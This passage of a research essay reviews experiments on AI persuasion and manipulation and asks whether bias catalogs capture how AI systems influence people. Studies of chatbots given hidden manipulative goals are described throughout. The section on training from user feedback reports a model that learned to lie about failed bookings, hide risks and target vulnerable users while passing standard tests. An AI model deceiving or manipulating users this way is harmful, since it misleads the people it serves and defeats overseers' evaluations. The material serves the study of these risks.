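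Some of those options weren't clearly harmful. The imaginary buyer of the fitness tracker had $150 to spend, cared about accuracy and wanted to use the device with an iPhone. The supposedly best tracker cost $140, had "fairly reliable accuracy" and worked best with Android phones. One of the supposedly harmful ones had excellent accuracy and worked smoothly with iPhones, but cost $160. A sensible person might well go $10 over budget for it. This may partly explain why so many people switched to a harmful option after talking to the neutral agent. It doesn't explain the difference between the agents, because everyone saw the same options, and the tracker the manipulative agents promoted was much worse. It could only be preordered from the maker's website and had no reviews.

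### Eight cues and three kinds of decision

The larger experiment came from Google DeepMind, and two of its authors had helped draw up the six mechanisms of persuasion. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, recruited 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India to talk to Gemini 3 Pro. They picked eight manipulative cues from the earlier list:

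- appeals to fear
- appeals to guilt
- othering and maligning, which means blaming or running down an out-group
- doubt in the environment, which means making people distrust the news, institutions or others around them
- doubt in the user's own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

Participants gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, learned more about the subject, and gave their opinion again. About a third talked to a model instructed to pursue a hidden goal and use the cues. Another third talked to a model given only the hidden goal. The rest turned over cards with short arguments that favored one side.

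The researchers ran the experiment in three domains. In public policy, people considered questions such as whether the police should use live facial recognition. In finance, they divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one. In health, they chose between two food supplements, one stronger and one with fewer side effects. Afterwards they could act on their opinion, for example by signing a petition, and could use some of their bonus payment to donate, invest or buy a trial of the supplement. The charities, funds and supplements were fictitious, but participants didn't learn this until the end.

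In the policy conversations, 30.3 percent of the model's replies contained at least one cue when it was told to use them, compared with 8.8 percent when it was given only the goal. The instruction had a much smaller effect on people. In the table, "strengthened" covers people who were neutral or already on the side the model or cards favored, and who moved at least half of the remaining distance toward it. "Flipped" covers people who started on the other side and crossed the midpoint. The percentages come from the counts that Akbulut and colleagues published.

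| Domain and change | Cards | Goal only | Goal and cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy, strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Policy, flipped | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance, strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Finance, flipped | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health, strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Health, flipped | 46% | 41% | 55% |

Including the two kinds of action, there were 12 comparisons between the models with and without instructions to use cues. Nine showed no significant difference. The other three, strengthened opinions in finance and both kinds of opinion change in health, favored the model told to use cues.

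Akbulut and colleagues correctly conclude that using more manipulative cues doesn't necessarily make manipulation more successful. In their counts, though, the model with the cues did at least slightly better on all 12 measures, by an average of about 6 percentage points for changes of opinion and 1 point for actions. Each person contributed to several measures, so this pattern is weaker evidence than 12 separate experiments would be. Still, it looks more like a small benefit that varies between subjects than no benefit. The cues would be more useful for changing survey answers than for getting donations or sales, where they would help very little.

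### Why the cues seemed to help in health

The largest gap was in health, where 55 percent of people switched supplements after talking to the model with the cues and 41 percent after talking to the model with only the goal. The cues may not explain this gap, because participants rated the goal-only model as much less knowledgeable, less helpful and more repetitive on health than on policy or finance. On health, it also did worse than the cards at strengthening opinions. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that Gemini's safeguards on health topics may have made it stick closely to the information in its instructions, which would make the conversation dull.

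The model with the cues got better ratings in health. On a five-point scale, people gave it 3.3 for knowledge, compared with 2.8 for the goal-only model. In policy the two models' scores were almost the same, at 4.4 and 4.3. Perhaps the instruction to use cues led the model to give fuller answers on health, and people responded to those. The researchers can't check this against the cues themselves, because they counted cues only in the policy conversations, not in the two domains where the instruction made a significant difference.

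Unlike the other model, the goal-only model was also instructed not to invent misinformation or deceive the participant. The gap between the models therefore reflects both the cues and the freedom to deceive, and the cues alone may have had even less effect than the table suggests. The instruction may also have reduced the number of cues in the goal-only model's replies. A company that told its chatbot to sell supplements and said nothing about honesty might see a rate well above 8.8 percent.

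### Which cues went with a change of mind

Akbulut and colleagues also found that people were less likely to change their minds in conversations with appeals to fear or guilt, and more likely to in conversations with othering or doubt in the environment. If these relationships are causal, some cues would partly offset others if a persuader used the whole list.

These links may not be causal. Suppose the model appeals to fear when someone keeps disagreeing. Fear would then appear mostly in conversations with stubborn people, and would seem to backfire even if it helped a little. The researchers acknowledge that they tested many combinations of cues and outcomes without correcting for the number of tests, so a few of the links could be flukes. To find out what effect fear has, they would have to tell the model to use it in some conversations and avoid it in others, chosen at random.

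Counting cues is also difficult. A second language model did the counting, and its labels matched those of experts on about 95 percent of clear examples but matched those of human judges on 57 percent of a harder set. In another small check, agreement between experts and the model scored 0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement between experts and laypeople scored slightly below 0. Whether a warning about crime is an appeal to fear or just a warning depends on how serious the danger is, which can't be judged from the words alone.

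A developer who tests a chatbot only on simulated users might greatly overestimate how often it manipulates real ones. When Akbulut and colleagues had another model play the participant, the share of replies with manipulative cues rose from 30.3 to 64.5 percent for the model told to use them, and from 8.8 to 22.3 percent for the model given only a goal.

After consulting experts, Akbulut and colleagues chose the eight cues they considered most important for tracking threats to people's ability to deliberate. They left out all five of the earlier list's entries under "alteration of choice environment", including anchoring, defaults and decoys, so the goal-only model could have used any of these without adding to its count. In finance, for instance, it could have opened by saying that many investors put 80 percent in the risky fund. That figure might have anchored the percentage the user then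 chose, and the counting model was not instructed to look for anchoring.

Cherry-picking, one item from that group, was present throughout. Both models argued for one side, and the cards also leaned toward one side. Because everyone got a selective account, the experiment can't show how much of the persuasion came from cherry-picking.

### Facts as a means of persuasion

The techniques explain little of the effect in these experiments, so something else must have moved people. Research on political persuasion suggests it was information. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025, in *Science*) compared ways of making a model more persuasive. According to Akbulut and colleagues' summary, how rich the model's replies were in facts mattered most, ahead of model size and tailoring messages to the individual. Telling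 the model to supply facts and evidence also made it more persuasive than telling it to use psychological strategies. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that models changed voters' minds in the United States, Canada and Poland by presenting relevant facts and evidence.

Some of the claims used in this seemingly rational persuasion were false. Hackenburg's team found that the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. A voter who hears a dozen specific claims about a rail project can't check them all during the conversation. If three are false, a voter who reasons well can still reach the wrong conclusion, as in the example of the insurer's reviews. A catalog of the listener's biases wouldn't help anyone find the false claims.

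A defender of catalogs could reply that packing a message with arguments does work through a bias, because people may treat the number of arguments as a sign of their quality without weighing each one. A tester could check this, without settling what to call the effect, by adding three obviously weak arguments to a message and comparing it with the original. The added arguments should make the message more persuasive if people mostly count, but do nothing or even put people off if they weigh each one.

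Some research has found that tailoring does matter. Akbulut and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Matz and colleagues in which messages that a model had tailored to people's psychological profiles were significantly more persuasive than general ones. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the findings may differ partly because researchers define and carry out personalization differently.

### Persuading without finding out what people know

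*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) uses a game to test whether a model looks for a vulnerability before trying to exploit it, as a human persuader usually has to. The persuader has to get another player, the target, to choose one of three policy proposals. Each proposal affects three things, such as the safety of AI systems, the speed of their development and public trust in them, which makes nine facts in all. The persuader knows all nine facts, including four that the target doesn't know.

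The researchers arranged the facts so that the persuader has to choose which ones to reveal. At the start, the target prefers a proposal that the persuader doesn't want. Two of the four facts the target lacks would make the target prefer the persuader's choice, but all four would make the target prefer a third proposal. Suppose the target wants safe systems and fast development. The persuader could reveal that proposal A speeds up development and that proposal C, the target's current favorite, makes systems less safe. It should say nothing about proposal B, which the target would like even better than A.

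Moore and colleagues compared human persuaders with o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025, on three kinds of target: a program that responded only to relevant facts, people playing a role with assigned values, and people acting on their own values. In half of the conditions, the persuader could see what the target knew and valued, and in the rest the persuader had to ask or guess.

| Target | Target's knowledge and values | o3 succeeded | Humans succeeded |
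|---|---|---|---|
| Program | Hidden | 6% | 29% |
| Program | Shown | 65% | 22% |
| People with assigned values | Hidden | 51% | 34% |
| People with assigned values | Shown | 66% | 35% |
| People with their own values | Hidden | 43% | 37% |
| People with their own values | Shown | 94% | 54% |

Against the program, o3 did very badly when it had to find out what the target knew. It asked fewer questions than human persuaders and revealed about five facts per game, twice as many as they did, which often gave away the facts it needed to hold back. The same approach worked against people. When people acted on their own values and o3 couldn't see those values, it again revealed about five facts per game and asked only 0.6 questions, while human persuaders revealed 2.6 facts and asked 1.3 questions.

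But with human targets, o3's lead over human persuaders was statistically significant only when it could see the target's knowledge and values. The 94 percent also comes from just 18 games, and Moore and colleagues had to discard more than half of the games in that experiment, mostly because the target's first choice didn't match the values the target had given in a survey. So the study shows that a model can persuade people at least as often as human persuaders do without asking them much. It doesn't show that knowing the target is useless, since o3 seems to have used that knowledge well when it was given it.

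For the games with assigned values, Moore and colleagues worked out what the program would have chosen after each conversation and compared this with the person's choice. By their assigned values, people essentially never chose worse than the program. They made the same choice in 61 percent of games, a different but equally good one in 20 percent, and a better one in 19 percent. The choices likely differed in part because the program always stuck with its first choice in a tie, while people may have gone along with the persuader when doing so seemed harmless. Agreeing to a harmless request isn't an error, so some of o3's success against these players didn't depend on any bias.

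Human persuaders are a modest standard for comparison. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found almost no average difference in persuasiveness between language models and people (0.02 on a scale nearly identical to d). Sampling error accounted for only about a quarter of the variation between results. The models ranged from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 and are now well out of date, so the average is weak evidence about the latest systems.

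### What this means for catalogs

The simplest reading of these experiments is that the named techniques don't work. Another is that they work, but a model with a goal already uses them, so naming them adds nothing. Because Sabour and colleagues didn't report the goal-only agent's tactics, both readings fit their results equally well. The second reading fits DeepMind's policy results less well. The share of replies containing the cues more than tripled when the model was instructed to use them, but the share of people who changed their opinion rose by only 1 to 4 points. If those eight cues had caused most of the opinion change, tripling their use should have had a larger effect.

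On this evidence, publishing a list of manipulation techniques gives little help to someone who wants to misuse a capable model. Sabour and colleagues gave a similar reason for publishing the prompts behind their manipulative agents, arguing that the main danger is the hidden objective and that elaborate tactics add little to it. A scammer only needs to give the model an objective, such as "get the user to choose the pre-order".

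A filter for listed techniques could therefore also miss most of the influence. Suppose a developer trains a policy chatbot until cues appear in 9 percent of its replies instead of 30 percent. The developer could report a large fall in manipulation, but the DeepMind figures suggest that if the chatbot still had a hidden goal, it would change nearly as many minds as before. Removing the cues would still be worthwhile, because frightening or shaming people is objectionable even when it fails to persuade them. But to find out whether users are safe from the hidden goal, the developer would have to compare their choices with the ones they would have made if the chatbot had no such goal.

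This gives some reason to doubt the fifth premise, that AI systems will manipulate people mostly in ways that a catalog names. It isn't decisive, because a model could be using a bias that nobody counted. For example, o3 is in a sense framing the facts when it picks which ones to reveal, and the order may matter when Gemini describes a fund's possible gains before its losses. Researchers who look only for guilt and false urgency will record both as ordinary information.

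### A direct test of the four biases

None of these experiments told a persuader to use anchoring, framing, defaults or loss aversion by name and measured how much more persuasive that made it. The closest is a study by Kalashnikova and colleagues that Pilli and Nallur describe. Chatbots and robots used nudges based on status quo bias and conformity to encourage ecological behavior, and they changed opinions more than human speakers did. The study compared who delivered the nudges, so measuring what the biases contributed would require the same chatbot to also make its case without them.

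A direct test could use a decision with a checkable answer, such as which of two phone contracts costs less for a given user. Every version of the chatbot would have the same hidden goal of selling the more expensive contract, and the same rule about honesty. One version would get only the goal, while four others would each also be told to use a different bias and how it works. To check that these instructions changed the replies, people who didn't know which version they were reading would count the anchors, frames, defaults and warnings of loss in all five sets of conversations. If the goal-only version already used anchors as often as the anchoring version did, a null result would mean only that the anchoring instruction was redundant.

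For that reason, the test should also include conversations in which the researchers control the technique themselves. The chatbot could mention a price of $90 a month to some users and $40 to others before they say what they are willing to pay, with the rest of the message identical. Comparing the two groups would show the effect of the anchor, while the conversations with instructions would show the effect of telling the chatbot about anchors. A catalog could be right about how anchors affect people even if giving that information to a chatbot doesn't make it more persuasive.

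The test would need many more people than Sabour and colleagues had. If 60 percent of users choose the expensive contract after talking to the goal-only version, an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise to 65 percent would require about 1,470 people per version. Five versions would take about 7,350 people, which is fewer than DeepMind recruited. DeepMind's finance conversations might provide a first look at anchoring, since users chose a percentage after getting the model's advice. Researchers could check whether people ended up closer to the first percentage the model mentioned. But the model may have picked that number in response to what the user had already said, so researchers would still need to run the experiment.

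## Machines that search for weaknesses without a list

The chatbots in those experiments didn't learn from the people they talked to. Their techniques came from their instructions or from earlier training. A persuader can also learn from its targets' responses, and what this means for bias catalogs depends on how freely it can learn:

- A system that follows a list uses the techniques in its instructions, as the chatbot with 11 manipulation tactics did.
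- A system that learns to choose from a list also starts with named techniques, but uses feedback to work out which ones succeed with which targets.
- A system that uses adaptive search tries ways of influencing people, observes the responses and keeps what works. Nobody has to name a technique or understand why it works.

Adaptive search is the hardest test of the fifth premise, that machine persuaders will mostly use methods in the catalog. If a search that starts without a list keeps finding methods that are already in the catalog, the catalog is a good guide to what machines will do.

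### An adversary that practiced on a model of people

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) built the best-known system of this kind, described in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*. Training a program by trial and error on real people would have required far too many of them, so they trained it on a simulated person. They first collected the choices of people doing a task normally, and trained a neural network to predict each person's next choice from what had happened so far. Then they froze this network and trained a second one, the adversary, to steer its choices. The adversary earned a reward whenever the simulated person did what the researchers wanted, and became more likely to repeat the actions that had earned it. Finally, the researchers tested the adversary on new people from Mechanical Turk.

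| Task | People behind the stand-in | People tested | Adversary's goal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two squares | 484 | 157 | Make people prefer one square | They chose it 70% of the time; equal choice would be 50% |
| Pressing a key or holding back | 770 | 139 | Cause errors | 11.7 errors per person, against 9.5 with a random order |
| Investing with a partner | 232 | 209 | Earn as much as possible | Earned more than a partner that repaid at random |
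| Investing with a partner | 232 | 155 | Make earnings equal | Smaller gap than with a random partner |

In the task with squares, people earned a cent each time they picked a square that carried a reward. Before each choice, the adversary set which squares carried a reward. It had to assign each square exactly 25 rewards in total, so it couldn't make one square worthless.

Simulations showed how the adversary got around this rule. It usually began by rewarding the target square several times in a row. Once the simulated person had settled there, it put the other square's rewards in rounds when the person was unlikely to choose that square. It rewarded the target only occasionally, which was enough to keep the person there, and briefly raised the rate if the person strayed. Some simulated people tended to try the other square once, get nothing and go back. For them, the adversary put a reward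 on the other square just after they had left it.

The experiment shows control over people's choices, but not that the control harmed them. People who preferred the square that had paid them more often were drawing a sensible conclusion from what they had seen, and they may not have lost money. Someone who picked the target square every time would have collected all 25 of its rewards, about as many as anyone could expect if the rewards had been assigned at random.

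In the key-pressing task, people did make mistakes by their own standards. They had to press a key when they saw a common shape and hold back when they saw a rare one. The adversary controlled when the rare shapes appeared, without seeing how anyone responded. It put more of them late in the task, when people were more likely to slip up, but kept them spread out, perhaps because a cluster would have put people on their guard. Psychologists already knew that attention fades during long, dull tasks, so the search found a new way to use a known weakness. It added only 2.2 errors over 350 trials.

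In the investing game, each person got 20 units in each of ten rounds and could give some or all of them to a partner. The experimenters tripled this amount, and the partner chose how much to return. The adversary trained to earn the most began with generous repayments, as con artists have long done to win trust, then cut them sharply and returned nothing in the last round. The adversary trained to equalize earnings also started generously, but later repaid in proportion to what the person had invested.

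Dezfouli and colleagues describe such tactics as implicit generalizations of the traditional cognitive biases and leave a detailed comparison to future research. They could describe the tactics only by running simulations and watching, even though the networks trained on human choices to stand in for people had only 3 to 10 units, according to the supplement.

### What a textbook model of learning leaves out

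The same team trained another adversary against Q-learning, a standard learning formula that keeps a running estimate of the reward from each option. This adversary got the formula to choose the target 73 percent of the time, but managed only 58 percent against the network trained on human choices. The adversary trained against the human network managed only 55 percent against the formula. Each adversary had exploited something particular to the opponent it trained against, so the one trained against the human network must have relied on details of human learning that the formula lacks.

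Later research supports this. Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026) used neural networks to analyze a large dataset of people learning from rewards and found that successful models need flexible memories that track detailed representations of the past. This calls into question popular models that only adjust a single prediction up or down. *Data-driven equation discovery reveals nonlinear reinforcement learning in humans* (2025) used algorithms that search for equations and also found that the usual linear formula is too simple. A persuader that fits a neural network to people's behavior could exploit such details before any psychologist has described them.

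Still, 50 percent is a weak baseline for the task with squares, because a psychologist who knew a few principles, such as rewarding the target early, might have done as well as the adversary. Dan and Loewenstein (2019), in *From choice architecture to choice engineering*, launched a competition to compare such principles with mathematical models, and Dezfouli's team took its task and its 484 participants from their work. *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein, 2025) reported that academic teams designed reward schedules to bias people's choices as much as possible, and that the most successful approach used a quantitative model. A principle such as "reward the target early" doesn't specify how many rewards to give or when to stop, but a model can calculate both. The winning approach could therefore have won without discovering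 a new bias, by turning familiar principles into an exact schedule.

### Detecting an adversary by its effects

Testers may be able to detect an exploit that has no name by what it does to people. George, Iyer and colleagues propose a way to do this in *Attractor Inversion*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML. They reanalyzed the tasks with the squares and the key, using networks of only four units, which are small enough to map.

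If someone keeps choosing one square and getting nothing, the network's preference shifts for a while and then settles at a value called a fixed point. In ordinary play, it settled at −0.24 on a log-odds scale, equivalent to choosing a given square about 44 percent of the time. With the adversary, it settled at 1.11, or about 75 percent. George and colleagues conclude that the adversary changes the whole pattern of how people respond to rewards, instead of just pushing them one choice at a time.

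Their proposed audit would fit one of these networks to each user's log of choices, calculate its fixed point and flag any fixed point that drifted outside the normal range. An advantage of this audit is that it needs no list of techniques. But harmless changes can cause drift too. If a music service gets better at recommending songs, its users may become more willing to come back after a bad recommendation. An auditor would still have to find out what the company was rewarding and why. The audit also requires many repeated choices with clear rewards, which a single conversation about a pension doesn't provide.

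George and colleagues also report that they can predict who is susceptible. A person's fixed point before any manipulation had a correlation of −0.60 with susceptibility, and the 36 percent of people who resisted had started out nearly indifferent. This may be less impressive than it sounds. If susceptibility means how far someone moved, and the adversary moves most people to about the same place, people who start further away must move further. The slope would then be −1 whatever the cause, and theirs was −0.86.

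### Learning to choose from a list

Ju, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models*, trained models to choose among 11 psychological strategies, including framing, flattery, scarcity, repetition and appeals to authority. The models tried to persuade language models, not people, to accept a false claim, for example that the writer Eugen Roth worked in Paris when he worked in Munich. The researchers had the persuaders write messages using different strategies, then trained them on pairs of messages about the same fact, making the successful message in each pair more likely and the failed one less likely.

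The table gives success rates on 1,919 new facts. The first two columns of figures show models that were not told to use any particular strategy. The last column shows untrained models that had to use one strategy every time.

| Model | Untrained, free choice | Trained, free choice | Untrained, best single strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.0% | 30.2% | 41.6% (scarcity) |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 44.4% | 40.8% | 55.3% (repetition) |
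| Falcon 3 7B | 68.1% | 69.6% | 76.1% (fluency) |

When the models chose their own strategies, the gains from training were small enough to be chance, and Qwen got worse. Ju and colleagues nevertheless conclude that training significantly improved persuasion. Telling an untrained model to use one good strategy every time worked much better than letting a trained model choose. Training did help Llama carry out some strategies when the researchers chose them. With flattery, for example, its success rate rose from 20.8 to 33.5 percent. Llama seems to have become better at using the listed strategies, but not much better at choosing among them.

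The best strategy also differed from model to model, and nobody knows whether any of these rankings would hold for people. In an earlier test of four models, including GPT-4o, flattery lowered the success rate of all four. This is weak evidence about how flattery affects people, because they might care about being complimented.

Falcon may have moved beyond the list during training. When GPT-4o sorted the messages by strategy, the share of Falcon's messages that fit none of the 11 listed strategies rose from 3.8 percent before training to 10.8 percent after. The shares for Llama and Qwen fell slightly. Someone would have to read Falcon's messages to tell whether any use a new technique, because "other" means only that GPT-4o couldn't place them.

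### Language models that learn from reward

A language model can also learn to manipulate people through reward, without a list of their weaknesses. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama 3 8B on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The model had already received safety training and at first behaved well in most conversations. Within a few rounds of training, it began to do harmful things that earned approval. When a booking tool failed, it told users the booking had gone through or tried to talk them out of the trip, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. It encouraged users who wanted to take drugs, and left out the risks when others asked whether to try something harmful.

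In one version, only 2 percent of the users in therapy-like conversations rewarded this kind of encouragement. The model learned to recognize them from their background descriptions and gave everyone else appropriate advice, so a tester who tried it on typical users would have found nothing wrong. Standard tests for toxicity and for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) often rated the manipulative models no worse than the originals. Using another model to remove problematic conversations from the training data helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

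Lying about a booking is not a new technique, but a catalog of listeners' biases would miss it. Choosing whom to manipulate is a kind of adaptation that a list of techniques also leaves out. In this experiment, though, the model could tell users apart because the researchers had used another model to describe some as gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot, and others as independent.

Later studies trained models to persuade. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a small Llama model to persuade a larger one. The trained model became more persuasive, including with targets from two other model families, but was still less persuasive than frontier models. The paper concludes that the model learned principles from Bayesian persuasion, an economic theory about choosing what to reveal to someone who updates their beliefs correctly.

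Persuasion can be profitable even when the buyer reasons perfectly. Suppose an insurance policy suits 30 of every 100 users, and each user will buy it if there is at least an even chance that it suits them. Without advice, each user sees only a 30% chance, so nobody buys. If a chatbot recommends the policy to all 30 users it suits and to 30 of the other 70, a user who gets the recommendation has an even chance of being suited to the policy, even if they know exactly how the chatbot picks people. All 60 therefore buy, and half of them get a policy that doesn't suit them. A model that found this method by trial and error could sell the policy without exploiting the buyers' cognitive biases.

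### Targets built from psychological theories

*Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses more difficult targets. In its simulated environment, PersuArena, a language model plays a person with a hidden reason for resisting. The person may be certain of an opposing belief, see the proposal as a threat to their identity, dislike pressure or have mixed feelings. Written rules based on psychological research govern how the target reacts. For example, if the persuader uses the same strategy more than twice without progress, the target becomes permanently resistant to it.

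The persuader started as a small model, Qwen3-4B. It earned reward for the target's final decision, for another model's rating of its strategy, and for changing the target's attitude along the way. To measure attitude, the software asked the target three yes-or-no questions after each reply, out of the persuader's sight. One was whether the target felt more open to the proposal than before. For each question it subtracted the probability of "no" from the probability of "yes", then averaged the three results to get a score B between −1 and 1. The reward for a turn was

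(B after the turn − B before the turn) / 2

A turn that raised B from −0.2 to 0.4 therefore received a reward of 0.3. After training, the persuader won full agreement in 52.5 percent of 120 new scenarios. Claude Haiku 4.5, the best of five models given only instructions, reached 25.8 percent. The choice of reward strongly affects what such a search finds. When trained without the reward for changing attitudes, the persuader reached 35.8 percent. When trained with only that reward, it reached 19.2 percent, because it made targets more receptive but often failed to get a decision.

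The persuader also learned, without being told, to begin by asking about the target's concerns. It did this in roughly 80 percent of its opening messages, then moved on to detailed plans and requests for a commitment, an approach familiar to salespeople. The environment favored asking questions because each target had a hidden reason for resisting that the persuader needed to find. By contrast, o3 asked very few questions when it persuaded people in the policy game. Asking first may be a good way to persuade people too, but PersuArena can't establish that.

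### What a simulated person leaves out

A persuader that practices on simulated people may learn to exploit weaknesses that real people don't have, and it can't discover real weaknesses that the simulation lacks. PersuArena's targets have the resistance types and reactions that the designers wrote for them, plus any habits of the language model playing the part. The trained persuader won full agreement from two models it hadn't practiced on, GPT-5.6 Luna in 75 percent of 60 scenarios and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 45 percent, which makes it less likely that its method relied on a quirk of one model. But language models are trained on much of the same text, so they may share quirks that people don't have.

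Some of that text is research on biases, which makes it harder to test a catalog this way. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) showed models the abstracts of papers on loss aversion and then offered them a series of bets. One abstract was from the meta-analysis by Brown and colleagues, which put people's average loss weight λ at 1.96. Another was from a 2025 reanalysis of the same data, coauthored by Yechiam, which found a λ of only 1.07 in studies where gains and losses covered the same range and the bets came in no particular order. ChatGPT-4o's λ was 1.79 after the first abstract, 1.04 after the second, and 1.09 with no abstract.

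The researchers had told the models to answer using only the information provided, so some of this was due to that instruction. In another experiment, the models were given invented results without the instruction, and their answers still followed those results. Qwen's average λ was 1.74 when the people in the invented study were loss averse and about 0.94 when they favored gains. Whether the study supposedly had 43 participants or 10,583 made almost no difference.

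Suppose a company tells its simulated customers that people are loss averse, then trains a persuader on them. The persuader will probably learn to warn of losses, and the company may think it has independently confirmed the catalog. If the company leaves the instruction out, the simulated customers may hardly respond to losses, and the persuader will learn that such warnings are useless. In both cases, what the persuader learns would depend more on the instructions than on the customers the company wants to reach.

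In *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) describe software they built to rerun published studies on simulated participants. They recommend it for checking procedures and trying out designs, but say that simulated runs don't replace human evidence for claims about people.

This problem affects Dezfouli's method less because its stand-ins were trained on human choices and the researchers then tested the adversaries on other people. But the adversary in the squares task still scored higher against the stand-in (76 percent) than against people (70 percent). The stand-in was trained only on ordinary play, so its predictions could go wrong when an adversary created unusual situations. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest retraining it on people's responses to the adversary and repeating the process. A company with a popular chatbot could skip the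 stand-in, test many versions directly on its users, and keep the best one.

### Searching for contradictory choices

Algorithms can also search for new biases without being used to influence anyone. In *From Predictive Algorithms to Automatic Generation of Anomalies*, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024) used them to look for choices that contradict expected utility theory. According to this theory, each outcome has a numerical value called its utility, and a person picks the option with the highest probability-weighted average utility.

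A famous contradiction is the Allais paradox, from 1953. Many people prefer $1 million for certain to an 89 percent chance of $1 million, a 10 percent chance of $5 million and a 1 percent chance of nothing. In the theory's terms, with amounts in millions, this means that

0.11 u(1) > 0.10 u(5) + 0.01 u(0)

Many of the same people also prefer a 10 percent chance of $5 million to an 11 percent chance of $1 million, which means that

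0.10 u(5) + 0.01 u(0) > 0.11 u(1)

No utilities can fit both choices. The economist Maurice Allais found this pair of choices by intuition. Mullainathan and Rambachan replaced the intuition with a neural network trained on data that Peterson and colleagues published in 2021, in which 14,711 people made over a million choices between bets. In one of their procedures, two programs compete. The first proposes sets of choices, the network predicts what people would pick, and the second tries to find utilities that fit the predictions. If the second program can't find any, the choices are a candidate anomaly.

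For bets with two possible payoffs, their procedures found 881 anomalies. Of these, 36 belonged to a family that includes well-known effects, and 92 belonged to two types that Mullainathan and Rambachan believe nobody had described. This example of one new type comes from an earlier run on simulated choices:

| | First choice | Second choice |
|---|---|---|
| Riskier option | 22% chance of $6.71, 78% chance of $8.98 | 49% chance of $6.71, 51% chance of $8.98 |
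| Safer option | $7.17 for certain | 45% chance of $7.17, 55% chance of $8.04 |

The simulated person takes the safer option in the first choice and the riskier one in the second. But in the second choice, the safer option is better than before and the riskier one is worse, so anyone who took the safer option first has no reason to switch.

Mullainathan and Rambachan then tested 60 of the anomalies they generated from the network on new participants, who made choices with real payoffs. Their choices contradicted expected utility theory about as often as people's choices do in the Allais paradox. This is much better evidence of a human bias than a result from simulated people alone, though Mullainathan and Rambachan call it preliminary.

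The new types are also connected to the catalogs, because they are new consequences of a mechanism that psychologists had named decades earlier. Prospect theory holds that a change in probability matters more near 0 or 100 percent than in the middle, and the procedures had found the same types in simulated choices that followed this rule.

The other 753 anomalies would probably interest a persuader more, because they involve choices that would be mistakes for anyone who wants more money. In these, the network predicted that people would choose one option even though the other gave at least as good a chance of reaching every amount of money. But the experiment with new participants left these cases out, and some may come from people in the original study who clicked through without reading. To exploit any of the anomalies, a persuader would also have to turn an odd choice between bets into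 an offer that someone might meet in ordinary life.

### How new the discoveries are

The table sorts the main results by what the search found and whether the researchers confirmed it on people.

| Search | Confirmed on people? | What it found | How new it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards on two squares | Yes | Hide one square's rewards, and time the others to suit each person | Familiar parts in a new combination |
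| Order of shapes | Yes | Put more of the rare shapes late in the task | A known weakness |
| Investing game | Yes | Win trust, then stop repaying | An old trick |
| Chatbot trained on ratings | No | Lie, leave out risks and pick out willing users | Old tactics, with learned targeting |
| Persuader in PersuArena | No | Ask about concerns, then press for a commitment | A known sales method that the simulation favors |
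| Contradictory choices | Yes | Two new types of reversal | New effects of a known mechanism |

None of these searches clearly found a weakness that psychologists had no term for. *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans*, a talk published by the AI safety organization FAR.AI, gives a better example from vision. It describes subtle changes to images that researchers designed to fool computer vision systems. The changes also biased what people perceived, and larger changes had larger effects. Bias catalogs have no entry for a faint pattern that makes a picture look slightly more like a truck. This isn't persuasion in the ordinary sense, but it shows that a search for ways to fool machines can find an influence on people that nobody would have thought to list.

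The searches also ran in restricted settings. The adversary in the squares task could only place rewards, so it could not have discovered a new kind of argument. The language models could write anything, but they practiced on simulated people. None of these systems searched freely in conversation with real people, where unnamed exploits might be easier to find.

Whether an exploit counts as named also depends on how much the name has to explain. "Partial reinforcement", which means rewarding a behavior only some of the time, describes one part of what the adversary did with the squares. Someone who knew only the term couldn't work out which square to reward in round 37 for a person who had just switched. A tester needs to know whether the named parts account for the effect. Researchers could ask psychologists to use a catalog to design a reward schedule under the same rules, then compare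 it with the adversary's on new people. They could also shuffle the timing of the rewards in the adversary's schedule while keeping their number the same. If people still preferred the target square as strongly, the adversary's timing would not have mattered, but if the preference disappeared, the exploit would lie in the timing, which no catalog entry describes.

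## Whether a list of biases could be complete

The fifth premise is that a catalog lists most of the ways an AI system would manipulate people. Nobody can check whether a list is complete without knowing what counts as one entry, and psychologists haven't agreed on a rule for this. *A Functional Model of Sensemaking in a Neurocognitive Architecture* says that researchers have described biases in an ad hoc way, one task or field at a time. Two names can therefore refer to the same tendency, and one name can cover several, as "anchoring" does.

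### What counts as one entry

Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1991), in *Anomalies*, traced both the endowment effect and status quo bias to loss aversion. One of their mug experiments compared students who owned a mug and could sell it with students who had none and chose, at each price, between a mug and the money. Both groups would leave with a mug or cash, but the median owner valued the mug at $7.12 and the median chooser at $3.12, as loss aversion would predict.

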